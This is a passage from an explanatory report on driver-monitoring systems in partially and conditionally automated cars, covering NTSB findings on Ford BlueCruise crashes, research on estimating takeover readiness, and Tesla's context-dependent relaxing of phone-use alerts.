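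Either way, the count would have passed Euro NCAP's limit, 10 seconds in a 30-second period, between 14 and 8 seconds before impact, unless he had looked at the road long enough to clear it. Under the reset that NTSB describes, a single 2-second look would have been enough, and at least 13 seconds passed between the earlier alert and the start of his next long glance away. The surviving data aren't enough to tell whether he looked at the road for 2 seconds in that time.

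The driver's looks at the road in the last 5 seconds gave him little chance to see the danger. Drivers recognize a stationary car ahead mainly by how fast its image grows. Assuming a steady speed, the image grew by about an eighth during the look that began 3.6 seconds before impact. It grew by about a third during the look that began 1.6 seconds before impact, but that look also lasted only 0.4 seconds. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

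Laboratory studies suggest that people's expectations also affect whether they notice hazards. In one study cited by the NTSB, people could spot sudden, obvious hazards in video clips lasting less than half a second, but half the clips contained a hazard. In another study, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and participants missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a quiet highway at 9:48 p.m. has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

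The NTSB concluded that a monitor that lets brief looks reset the timer does not effectively reduce visual distraction. It recommended that Ford add warnings for short distractions that add up over a longer period. The case for this is strong because the car already had the gaze data, so only the timing rule has to change. It is much less certain how long the driver should have to look at the road to clear the accumulated total.

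### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the car's monitor placed the driver's gaze on the front windshield for all of the last 5 seconds and wrongly recorded her as attentive, with high confidence. No timing rule would have helped, because the monitor recorded no glance away.

The monitor's camera had also photographed her 2 seconds before impact. She was sitting upright and facing forward with her eyes open. At the edge of the image, her left hand held a dark object with a straight lower edge and curved corners, with her thumb around the side facing her. It looked like the bottom of a phone resting at the top of the steering wheel.

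NTSB investigators tested this explanation in November 2024 at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, using a parked 2022 Mach-E and a live feed from its monitor. They adjusted the seat, the steering column and the posture of a stand-in driver to match the picture. The stand-in then looked at markers on and just below the windshield, first without a phone and then while holding one upright or sideways above the wheel. Each time he confirmed he was looking at a marker, the investigators noted the zone the monitor assigned.

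| Where the stand-in looked | Without a phone | Phone held sideways | Phone held upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield, either side | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left | Instruments | Alternated between the two | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Not tested | Not tested |
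| The phone | Not applicable | Windshield | Windshield |

When the stand-in looked at the markers, the monitor nearly always distinguished the windshield from the area just below it, except when he had to move his head to see around the phone. But whenever he looked at the phone, the monitor classified his gaze as on the windshield.

A monitor can't determine from gaze direction alone how far away the driver is focusing, so it can't distinguish looking at a phone held in front of the windshield from looking at the road beyond it. The Mach-E's camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it couldn't capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

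The eyes turn inward when they focus on something close. For a phone 60 centimeters away, their lines of sight meet at an angle of about 6 degrees, compared with almost zero for a car far ahead. A monitor could in principle use this angle to estimate distance, but it would need much more precise tracking than a system whose error can reach 4.1 degrees. It would probably be easier to place a camera near the rear-view mirror, with the driver's hands in view, and use software to detect the phone itself.

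The test shows that the monitor could mistake a glance at a phone for a glance at the road, but it doesn't prove that this happened in Philadelphia. The test involved one person, 3 inches taller than the driver, in a parked car. Investigators never obtained the driver's phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, though they wouldn't show her using other apps. She was also drunk, which could by itself explain why she didn't react. NTSB therefore said only that the monitor's limitations "would have permitted" her to use the phone without an alert, and that phone use was "likely".

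NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road. It cited Euro NCAP's phone tests as evidence that better performance is possible. Those tests include a phone held at the upper left or right of the steering wheel and one held up against the windshield, but the windshield position excludes the central area of the driver's view. A car could earn every point for detecting phones and still miss one held directly in front of the road, which may be close to what happened in Philadelphia.

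Ford's system was not unusually bad for its time. IIHS and Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other carmakers' partial automation. The Mach-Es were 2022 models, built before the Euro NCAP rules that NTSB compares them with took effect in January 2026.

### What gaze cannot show

A better camera could fix the Philadelphia error, and a better timing rule could fix the one in San Antonio. Some errors would remain even if a monitor measured exactly where the driver was looking at every moment.

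One reason is that the right place to look keeps changing. A driver about to change lanes needs the mirrors and side window more than the road straight ahead, and one who only stares through the windshield is neglecting the task. AttenD partly accounts for this with its allowance for mirrors. Euro NCAP does too. It awards no points for warning about looks at the mirrors or instruments, and instead rewards cars that make their collision warnings or automatic braking more sensitive during those looks. Both treat mirror checks as legitimate in general, but neither accounts for whether the mirror showed anything the driver needed to see.

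People also see more than they look at directly. A driver reading a display high on the dashboard may notice brake lights at the edge of their vision, while one looking down into the footwell almost certainly won't. Most timing rules count both as time looking away from the road, which may make them too strict about the high display. They are also too lenient whenever a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

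A driver can look at a hazard without understanding it, or understand it but wait for the car to brake. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues in which drivers detected a hazard ahead but expected the automation to deal with it. Their gaze at that moment would have met a monitor's definition of attention.

Gaze also does not show whether a driver has been drinking. If the Philadelphia driver had been holding nothing and looking straight at the stopped Hyundai, a perfect gaze tracker would still have classed her as attentive.

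## How readiness to take over is defined and estimated

To take over a car safely, a driver must look at the road, understand the scene, have their hands free and be alert enough to act. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) describes readiness as the driver state that predicts how well an intervention will go. An estimate of readiness is therefore a forecast, and it is hard to check against real takeovers.

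### What has to recover, and how fast

*The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, reviews experiments on what people do in an automated car before a takeover request. The researchers, most of whom work for carmakers, divide the driver's return to driving into five parts.

- The eyes have to find the road, and the driver has to notice the request in the first place.
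- The mind has to switch tasks and build up a grasp of the scene.
- The hands have to be free and the body has to face forward.
- The driver has to be alert, neither drowsy nor dulled by a long spell of watching.
- The driver has to intend to act, which may mean abandoning a game or a message halfway through.

These parts recover at different speeds, and their recovery partly overlaps. In one experiment in the review, drivers who had been playing Tetris on a mounted tablet first looked at the road about 2 seconds later than drivers who had been listening to an audiobook. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how soon they touched the wheel or switched off the automation.

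Drivers take longer to take over when their hands are occupied or their body is twisted. The rows below come from three different experiments, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| What drivers were doing | Time measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a bag on the back seat | 5.1 s to take over | 3 to 3.6 s for tasks done facing forward |
| Reading a magazine held in the hands | 5.0 s to switch off the automation | 3.5 s when playing Tetris on a mounted screen |
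| Reading a magazine, in a simulator | 6.1 s to take over (median) | 4.6 s with no task |
| Texting on a hand-held tablet | 1.78 s to put hands on the wheel | 1.33 s when the tablet was mounted |

Full hands delay steering more than braking. In another experiment, drivers who had been handling a toy inside a bag took about 0.7 seconds longer to change lanes, but the delay disappeared when they only had to stop.

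A driver's grasp of the scene is much harder to time, and the findings conflict. In one experiment, a demanding question-and-answer game made no significant difference to takeovers. In another, drivers on a phone call braked faster than drivers with nothing to do. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that mental work can either occupy the driver's attention or keep the driver awake. Drivers do seem able to get back to the controls before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 papers, cites evidence that the time drivers take to get back to the controls changes little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. It also cites an experiment in which drivers had 7 seconds to take over and first acted after about 2.9 seconds on average, but still had a poor grasp of the situation.

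A driver's alertness may not recover at all in the time available. An alarm can briefly rouse a sleepy driver, but too much arousal can cause an overreaction, and an alarm cannot sober up a drunk driver. A driver who is otherwise ready may still not intend to take over. In Victor's research, some drivers saw the hazard and waited for the car to deal with it.

### Time needed and time available

Marberger, Mielenz and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and applying the concept of Driver availability in automated driving*, turned this into a comparison of two times. A driver is available, their word for ready, when

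time needed to take over < time budget.

Under this definition, readiness depends on both the driver and the situation. A driver reading a magazine can be ready for a lane closure that the car detects early but not for one it detects late.

Suppose a Level 3 car is traveling at 30 meters per second, about 67 mph, and issues a takeover request 240 meters before a blocked lane. The neighboring lane is full, so the driver has to stop. The car would reach the obstruction in 8 seconds without braking. But stopping with firm braking, at 6 meters per second squared, takes 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 meters, so the driver has to start braking within the first 165 meters. That leaves a time budget of 165 ÷ 30 = 5.5 seconds.

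The table applies this budget to some of the typical takeover times in the experiments above.

| Before the request | Time needed | Time to spare | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a mounted screen | 3.5 s | 2.0 s | Yes |
| No task, in a simulator | 4.6 s | 0.9 s | Yes |
| Magazine held in the hands | 5.0 s | 0.5 s | Barely |
| Magazine, in a simulator | 6.1 s | −0.6 s | No |

The last driver starts braking with 57 meters left and hits the obstruction at about 33 mph. Researchers often count the time budget until the car would reach the obstruction, and by that count this driver would have had nearly 2 seconds to spare. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* avoids this error by first subtracting a safety distance. It also makes the test stricter by including the time the driver needs to stabilize the car in the takeover, whereas many studies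 stop timing at the first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

The times in the table are averages or medians from unhurried takeovers, so they don't show how long the slowest drivers took. EE World reports that in a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A poor signal also makes the slowest responses slower. In one experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe, the time within which 95% of drivers had responded rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds when distracted drivers missed a purely visual request.

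People also speed up when they have less time. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which drivers took 2.1 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds available, and 3.5 seconds when they had 11. The two sides of the inequality are therefore not independent. The measured time may be longer than the driver needed, or too short for the driver to do it well.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In the experiments they compare, takeovers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budgets left a further 6 seconds on average. That buffer is a rough guide at best, because in eight of the ten experiments behind it, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers tried, so the average partly reflects what they chose to test. With a very long budget, a driver may also see no reason for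 the request and take it for a false alarm.

No universally accepted threshold exists for how long a driver needs to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires at least 10 seconds for the transition to the driver, according to Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*. They think 10 seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity, but that a driver may need more time when an obstacle appears suddenly, on a city street or after an absorbing task.

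### The Leeds model

A car can calculate its time budget from speed and distance, but it must predict the driver's takeover time from the driver's state. *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation* (Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues, 2024) uses a method from the psychology of decisions to make that prediction. The researchers work at the University of Leeds and at Seeing Machines, which supplies driver monitors and funded the research.

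In an evidence-accumulation model, a person gathers noisy information until the total reaches a threshold, and then acts. Gonçalves and colleagues treat readiness as a head start. If R is the driver's readiness when the request arrives, the evidence after T steps of time is

E(T) = R + X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T,

and the driver acts when E reaches 1. Each X is a random amount from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the scenario. In a more complex scenario the mean is smaller, so the driver takes longer to reach the threshold. R is a weighted sum of whatever the monitor can measure about the driver's mental and physical state, and the researchers find the weights by fitting the model to experimental data.

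Gonçalves and colleagues also use the model to define a readiness threshold, which is the smallest R that gives at least a 99% chance of E reaching 1 within the time budget. They base the 99% on the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, which treats a hazard as highly controllable if more than 99% of drivers would avoid harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that drivers gather 0.9 units of evidence on average during the time budget, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Then 99% of them gather at least 0.9 − 2.33 × 0.16, or about 0.53, so a driver has to start with a readiness of 1 − 0.53, or 0.47. If a busier road cuts the average to 0.6, the required readiness rises to 0.77. A driver with a readiness of 0.6 would be ready for the first road but not the second.

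The researchers fitted the model to an earlier simulator experiment. In it, 28 people each went through two critical events in a hands-free Level 2 car while doing a memory task. After 100 seconds of automated driving, the car ahead braked hard and left them 3 seconds before a collision. The model had three inputs from the period before the request:

- gaze entropy, a measure of how unpredictably the eyes move around, which researchers use as a sign of mental load
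- the ratio of amplitude to speed in the driver's blinks, which indicates sleepiness
- the level of the AttenD attention buffer.

The simulated reaction times differed from the real ones by about half a second on average, which is a lot when the driver has only 3 seconds. The model predicted 88.5% of the crash outcomes correctly, but the paper's table of outcomes shows that always predicting "no crash" would have been right about 85% of the time. For trials that ended in a crash, the model predicted the outcome correctly only 45% of the time. (The paper calls this number an F1 score, but the table shows that it is the share of crashes the model correctly predicted.) Most of its errors were therefore dangerous ones, in which it rated a driver as ready who then crashed.

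Gonçalves and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and say it doesn't validate the model. They fitted and tested the model on the same 56 trials, and it would need refitting for every new scenario. They don't intend it to run in a car. The model is useful mainly for its definition of readiness, which is based on whether the driver avoids the crash and makes the required level depend on the road.

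### Who is behind the wheel

The model gives each indicator the same weight for every driver, but a second Leeds simulator study, also funded by Seeing Machines, suggests that differences between drivers matter a good deal. *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel* (Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 105 takeovers by 33 drivers. The people recruited included 12 with advanced training, such as police drivers and firefighters, and 15 who worked night shifts. The simulated Level 2 car drove at 70 mph for over two minutes at a time. Before taking over, drivers did a memory task, had a gray screen hide the road for 3 seconds in every 9, or both. In the critical events, they then had 3 or 4 seconds to take over before a collision.

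A machine-learning model then predicted each driver's reaction time from gaze, personal characteristics and the details of the event. Its average error was just under 0.3 seconds. The researchers measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

| Feature | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Advanced driver training | 0.215 |
| Blink measure of sleepiness | 0.126 |
| Position of the event in the session | 0.093 |
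| Driving experience | 0.089 |
| Age | 0.078 |
| Time spent looking at the road | 0.077 |

Two of the three inputs to the 2024 model, gaze entropy and the AttenD buffer, contributed so little that the researchers dropped them. This doesn't show that distraction is harmless, because the gray screen blocked the view on a fixed schedule and the buffer had little chance to vary as it would with a real phone.

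The ranking is preliminary for other reasons too. The study had only 33 participants, which is very few for judging the effects of age, experience and training, and these traits overlap. If takeovers by the same person were in both the training data and the test data, the model could also have used those traits to identify individuals. The study predicted only the speed of a response, not its quality, so a trained firefighter who reacts quickly in a simulator is not necessarily the safer driver.

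If the finding holds, a single fixed threshold will be too strict for some drivers and too lenient for others. Gonçalves and colleagues propose monitors that adapt to the individual. A car could measure its owner's blink pattern, but drivers would have to report their own training, and some could exaggerate it to be monitored less strictly.

### Driver-Net and the look of readiness

Gaze-based estimates also ignore the hands and body, which account for some of the largest delays. Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, trained a neural network on all of these. Three cameras in the Leeds simulator filmed 30 drivers from the front, from the passenger's side and over the shoulder. One part of the network processes the video itself, and another processes the head angle and the body and hand positions that other software extracts from the video. A final stage combines them and classifies the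 driver as "ready" or "not ready".

Head angle alone gave 43% accuracy, hand position 69% and body posture 71%, while the three together gave 87%. Adding the video raised accuracy to about 95%, with a best result of 95.1% on the test videos and 95.4% in cross-validation, where each part of the data is used in turn as the test set. The paper's headline figure is 95.8%, but its results list that number as precision, not accuracy.

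The cross-validation result is the better evidence. The paper's counts imply that only about 41 of the 398 test videos were labelled "ready", so a program that labelled every video "not ready" would have scored about 90% on the test videos, compared with 60% on the whole dataset.

More importantly, Driver-Net's labels are the subjective judgments of two expert reviewers, who watched the recordings and decided whether the driver looked ready in the last frame of each clip. Driver-Net therefore predicts how those reviewers would judge a driver. Rezaei and Azarmi did not test whether the drivers labeled "ready" went on to take over safely, or whether the others failed to. Reviewers who saw only the Philadelphia driver's posture might have judged her fairly ready.

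The timing also limits the result. The reviewers judged the driver about 2 seconds after the takeover request, and the network uses the last 1.6 seconds of video, so it mostly recognizes a driver who has already begun to respond. That could help determine whether the car should hand over control or stop by itself, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a driver who is still reading could respond in time.

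### Signals from the skin and heart

Physiological sensors might detect states that a camera can't see. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) reports an experiment in which 32 people, with an average age of 26, played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car until it reached a limit and they had to take over. The researchers recorded glances, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance, and compared several machine-learning methods for predicting how well the takeover would go.

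Skin conductance was the most useful predictor, followed by heart rate. Predictions were best when they used data from roughly the last 11 seconds before the takeover, a much longer window than Driver-Net's. The signals came before the driver responded, which is encouraging. Models that adapted to the individual also looked promising, in line with the later Leeds findings.

It is less clear how a car would collect these signals. Measuring skin conductance requires contact with the skin, and a Level 3 driver's hands are usually off the wheel. A wristband would work only if drivers wore it, and movement disturbs the readings. A high reading is also ambiguous, because both useful alertness and the tension of passively waiting for a hazard can raise skin conductance.

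In a second experiment, with 12 people, a flashing red box around the side mirror pointed out a second hazard, a vehicle about to enter the driver's blind spot. Drivers who saw the box were less likely to collide with that vehicle. The car can therefore shorten the time a driver needs by showing where to look.

### The missing ground truth

To check any of these estimates, researchers need a ground truth, which is a reliable record of which drivers were actually ready. They can observe readiness only when a takeover happens, so a drive without one doesn't show whether the driver could have coped at any given moment. The alarm that requests a takeover also changes the driver's state, which is what the monitor was trying to judge.

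Researchers can't fill the gap by staging dangerous takeovers on public roads. Road experiments use harmless takeover requests, sometimes with a hidden human driver standing in for the automation. Dangerous events are left to simulators, where crashes injure nobody but participants soon learn to expect them. In the 2025 Leeds study, an event's position in the session predicted reaction time better than age did. Experimenters also can't set a driver's readiness to a chosen level, because the same memory task may overload one person and make another more alert.

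Testing whether drivers meet the 99% standard would also take far more trials than the 56 in the experiment behind the Leeds model. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of drivers would avoid a crash, researchers would need about 300 independent trials without a crash for each combination of scenario and readiness level.

Researchers use substitute measures of readiness. Some ask drivers to rate their own readiness, and others ask experts to judge it from video. Reaction time is objective and easy to record, but a fast first input may be a bad one. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* warns that people who take over too quickly may be poorly prepared and drive less steadily afterwards. Short time budgets produce both quick responses and poor driving. A monitor trained on reaction time alone would give a better score to a driver who wrenches the wheel after one second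 than to one who checks the mirror and changes lanes after three.

Judging the driving that follows a takeover request is probably the best of the substitutes. *Predicting driver takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* sorted takeovers into good and bad by how people drove during the transition. But this requires deciding what counts as good, and Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in use and no accepted standard. For example, one group treats a large remaining time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while another points out that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

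### An international framework for partial automation

Standards writers have so far agreed more on vocabulary than on numbers. ISO/TS 5283-1, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (October 2025), covers only Level 2. It describes existing monitors and the rules that apply to them, reviews research on how drivers behave under partial automation, and offers a framework for comparing ways of assessing the driver.

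The ISO document's guidance on what to measure has separate headings for the driver's availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene. It includes engagement because it covers drivers who must supervise constantly. "Readiness" in this document therefore includes much that a Level 3 definition would leave out.

The document also discusses how to validate a monitor in a way that partly avoids the problem of missing ground truth. Its headings cover the risky behavior that occurs without a monitor, how well the monitor reduces it, how the car and monitor perform together in realistic rare events, and the effect on safety in the field. A carmaker could gather evidence on all of these without knowing how ready a given driver was at a given moment. But the document sets no specific technical requirements, so a carmaker can't use it to determine what result would be good enough.

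## Whether a monitor should require attention or readiness

A driver reading a message in a car that steers itself is not paying attention, but may still be able to take over in time. Whether the car should warn the driver depends on whether its monitor requires attention or readiness. The case for attention is that under partial automation, drivers have to notice hazards without a warning. The case for readiness is that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and that a strict gaze rule produces warnings about harmless glances. Tesla has moved toward a standard that allows more phone use when traffic is light.

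### Why a supervising driver has to look

For a driver on call, the comparison of time needed with time available starts at the takeover request. A supervising driver gets no such request, so the comparison has to include the time it takes to notice the hazard:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time from when the hazard is visible until it is too late.

Suppose a stopped car comes into view 5 seconds before it is too late to avoid it, and the driver needs 3 of those seconds to decide and act. That leaves 2 seconds to notice the car. A driver who starts a 4-second look at a phone just as the car appears will look up too late, however alert or well trained they are.

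This argument is sound for Level 2. A supervising driver can't be ready without paying attention, because attention keeps the time to notice short. But the formula also has a term for deciding, which a gaze monitor doesn't measure.

### Eyes on the hazard, hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens between seeing a hazard and acting on it. The researchers, all at Volvo Cars, ran three experiments with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on developing automation. Each participant sat at the wheel of an XC90 that drove itself around a rural test track for 30 minutes, following a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, stationary in the lane about 3 seconds ahead.

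In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told to supervise but got no reminders. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself this time. Six drivers steered around the object, and only one of them began before the car braked.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned drivers of the object, but it reminded them to watch the road if they looked away for too long or too often. Drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the system's limits. Drivers in the third had half an hour of training, which covered objects that the car would not detect and included a video on when to brake or steer. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

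| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The reminders did make drivers look at the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers in these two experiments had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite the hands-on rule had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds beforehand.

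Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, while those who didn't crash averaged 3.8. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but thought the car would do it. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they realized too late that they had to act. The car had driven without a mistake for half an hour and had slowed whenever the lead car did, and that experience seems to have outweighed the training for these drivers.

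Experiencing one earlier failure did not solve the problem either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car eventually steered itself back, so drivers who waited may have learned that they did not need to act.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, timed the same 76 drivers' reactions from the videos. Drivers could first see the object briefly from a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. (The 2018 paper gives 14 seconds, but the later paper's distance of 206 meters fits 11.) All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed.

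Both trust groups typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 meters at that speed. About half of those who crashed never steered. The hands-on rule did not make drivers steer sooner, although Pipkorn and colleagues think it might help with other failures, such as a sudden wrong turn of the wheel.

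A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also found that drivers made their first evasive move later under hands-off automation than when driving manually. It found only one difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, which the researchers suspect was due to chance. Here too, most of the delay seems to have come after the driver had seen the hazard.

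The 28% is not an estimate of what would happen on a public road, because the participants knew they were in a test, with researchers in the back seat and an obstacle that couldn't hurt them. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. Participants also rated their trust after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing. Even so, the experiments establish that a person can satisfy both a gaze rule and a hands-on rule and still fail to act.

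### Readiness would not have caught them either

The drivers who crashed would have looked ready by most measures, so checking readiness instead of gaze would probably not have identified them. Nearly all were awake and facing forward, and many had their hands on the wheel. They had a mistaken belief about what the car would do, which a readiness estimate based on posture, blinking or skin conductance does not measure.

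Gaze may even reveal that a driver trusts the car too much, if a monitor tracks it for long enough. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the same drives by Tivesten and others, which found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Slow reactions to the reminders were another warning sign. Drivers who trust the car too much apparently look away more, well before they need to intervene.

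However, some drivers at higher risk showed the opposite pattern, with their gaze unusually concentrated on the center of the road. A monitor that scores drivers only on looking ahead would give them a perfect score. These patterns also come from an after-the-fact analysis of a sample with only 21 crashes, so they would need to be tested on new drivers before a carmaker relied on them.

The complaint about harmless glances is partly fair. A one-second look at the speedometer adds at most a second to the time a driver takes to notice a hazard, and usually adds nothing because no hazard appears. In 2025 Tesla made its monitor less sensitive to brief glances, a change that its head of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, called "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. The small delay is a good reason to tolerate short glances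 but not long ones, since the driver finds out whether a glance was harmless only after looking up.

Supporters of readiness are right that attention is not enough. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old driver, who must still watch the road according to the company's fine print. Osmonbekov points out that the people who most need such a car may be the least able to supervise it. A driver of any age can watch the road and still react too slowly, for example when drunk. A Level 2 monitor therefore needs to check that the driver is awake and fit to drive, as well as watching the road.

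### Letting the standard follow the traffic

A carmaker could demand more of the driver when the risk is higher, instead of choosing one fixed rule. Drivers already do something like this. Tivesten and Dozza found that experienced drivers use the current and upcoming traffic situation to decide when to handle a phone, but that drivers may not leave enough extra margin for events they can't predict, such as the car ahead braking.

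European law also varies its demands, and its distraction rule allows longer glances away from the road at low speed. Speed is a good basis because the car measures it accurately and a slower car leaves more time to react. *Measuring Driver Perception* (2022), a paper from Delft University of Technology, sets the more ambitious goal of comparing what the driver is attending to with what they should be attending to. To do this, the car must be able to identify what deserves attention. According to the paper, current systems use rough rules that generally limit them to immediate hazards.

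Traffic density is a worse basis than speed for deciding how much attention a monitor should require. A supervising driver is there to handle hazards that the car will not, and the chance of one can be high on an empty road. The San Antonio crash happened on a quiet highway at night, and the Volvo test track had no traffic except the lead car.

Carmakers disagree about which traffic is safest for an inattentive driver. The few eyes-off systems on sale typically work only at low speeds in small areas, such as in stop-and-go traffic, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026), a Reuters report. Their makers therefore let drivers look away in congestion, while Tesla's monitor appears to do roughly the opposite and require more attention there.

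### Tesla and the phone

Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and follows a route without requiring hands on the wheel. On December 4, 2025, someone on X asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, whether drivers could text while using the latest version, 14.2.1. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Musk had told shareholders a month earlier that Tesla was close to allowing it, after a careful look at the safety statistics, because "that's really what people want to do".

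The monitor uses the cabin camera to track the driver's eyes. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported that, at the time, a driver who looked down at a phone for too long usually got a warning, and the car could eventually switch FSD off and record a strike. Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025) describes a road test of version 14.2.1 in different levels of congestion. The tester could use a phone without alerts in some conditions, but heavy congestion triggered alerts to watch the road. Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Update Now Allows Phone Use in Certain Traffic Conditions*, an aggregator's summary of hands-on tests, adds that the car still gave warnings on highways.

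These informal tests show that the alerts varied, but not what rule the software follows. The alerts may work differently in version 15, which Tesla released in November 2026.

Tesla's written instructions are stricter than Musk's reply. The Model Y manual that Rogelberg quotes says, "Do not use handheld devices while using Autopilot features." Rogelberg treats Autopilot and FSD as separate products, but the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page in Tesla's Model S manual groups FSD with "other Autopilot features." That page also requires drivers to be fully attentive and ready to take over at all times. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) confirms that FSD was still a Level 2 system in August 2026 and that the driver was responsible throughout.

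The law didn't change either. Texting while driving is illegal in every US state except Montana, according to federal figures that Rogelberg cites. Particle.news reports that officials in Arizona, New York and Illinois said their texting bans have no exceptions. The manual and most state laws therefore still prohibited the phone use that Musk called allowed, even if the car might not warn about it.

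Musk's case rests on safety statistics. If cars running FSD crash rarely enough, a texting driver in one might be safer than an attentive driver steering by hand. Another, more practical argument for leniency is that a driver who gets too many warnings may switch the automation off and text while steering, which is worse.

The statistics come from cars with people supervising them. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at IIHS, told Rogelberg that encouraging drivers to do other things changes how the driver and the technology work together, so earlier safety assessments no longer apply. The crash rate excludes failures that attentive drivers caught, and a texting driver would catch fewer of them. Tesla now claims that version 15 is 25 times safer, but Electrek objects that the calculation lacks driving data (Cole, 2026, *Tesla rolls out V15 Full Self-Driving with Reality View*).

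A more basic objection is that the system that assesses the traffic is the same one the driver is supposed to supervise. If the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle, it will also classify the road as clear, and may relax the monitor just when the driver needs to look. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect for 10,000 hazards, of which the car misses 100.

| | Same rule everywhere | Rule relaxed when the car sees no hazard |
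|---|---|---|
| Driver is watching when the car detects the hazard | 80% | 90% |
| Driver is watching when the car misses it | 80% | 40% |
| Driver is watching, average over all hazards | 80% | 89.5% |
| Hazards that neither the car nor the driver sees | 20 | 60 |

The relaxed rule improves average attention but triples the number of hazards that nobody sees. It makes drivers most attentive to the hazards the car has already detected.

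How serious this is depends on how often the car misreads a scene without registering uncertainty. This does happen, and in October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after complaints that cars had run red lights or swerved into other lanes. It linked the software to six crashes. Tesla could reduce the problem by basing the rule on information that doesn't depend on the car's current view of the road, such as speed, road type and reported roadworks. It could also set a fixed minimum for the monitor's strictness and use traffic only to raise it. Neither change would help with a stopped car on a highway that the map shows as clear.

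### Eyes-off cars and readiness

Readiness is the natural standard when the car watches for hazards. General Motors plans to offer eyes-off highway driving on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV, in 2028. In October 2026 it said it would extend this to its pickups and other large SUVs, without giving a date, Claims Journal reports. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, said the system "actually gives you your time back", but drivers would lose that benefit if the monitor required attention.

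Some evidence suggests that people can do this job if the request comes early enough. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compares the Volvo supervisors with drivers in another test-track experiment who did not have to supervise. Their car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. All of them took over, none crashed, and they drove about as well as they did after a period of manual driving. Pipkorn thinks the timing of the request is the likely reason. The automated drives lasted under 15 minutes and the two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the request. The finding also doesn't extend to hazards that the car never detects.

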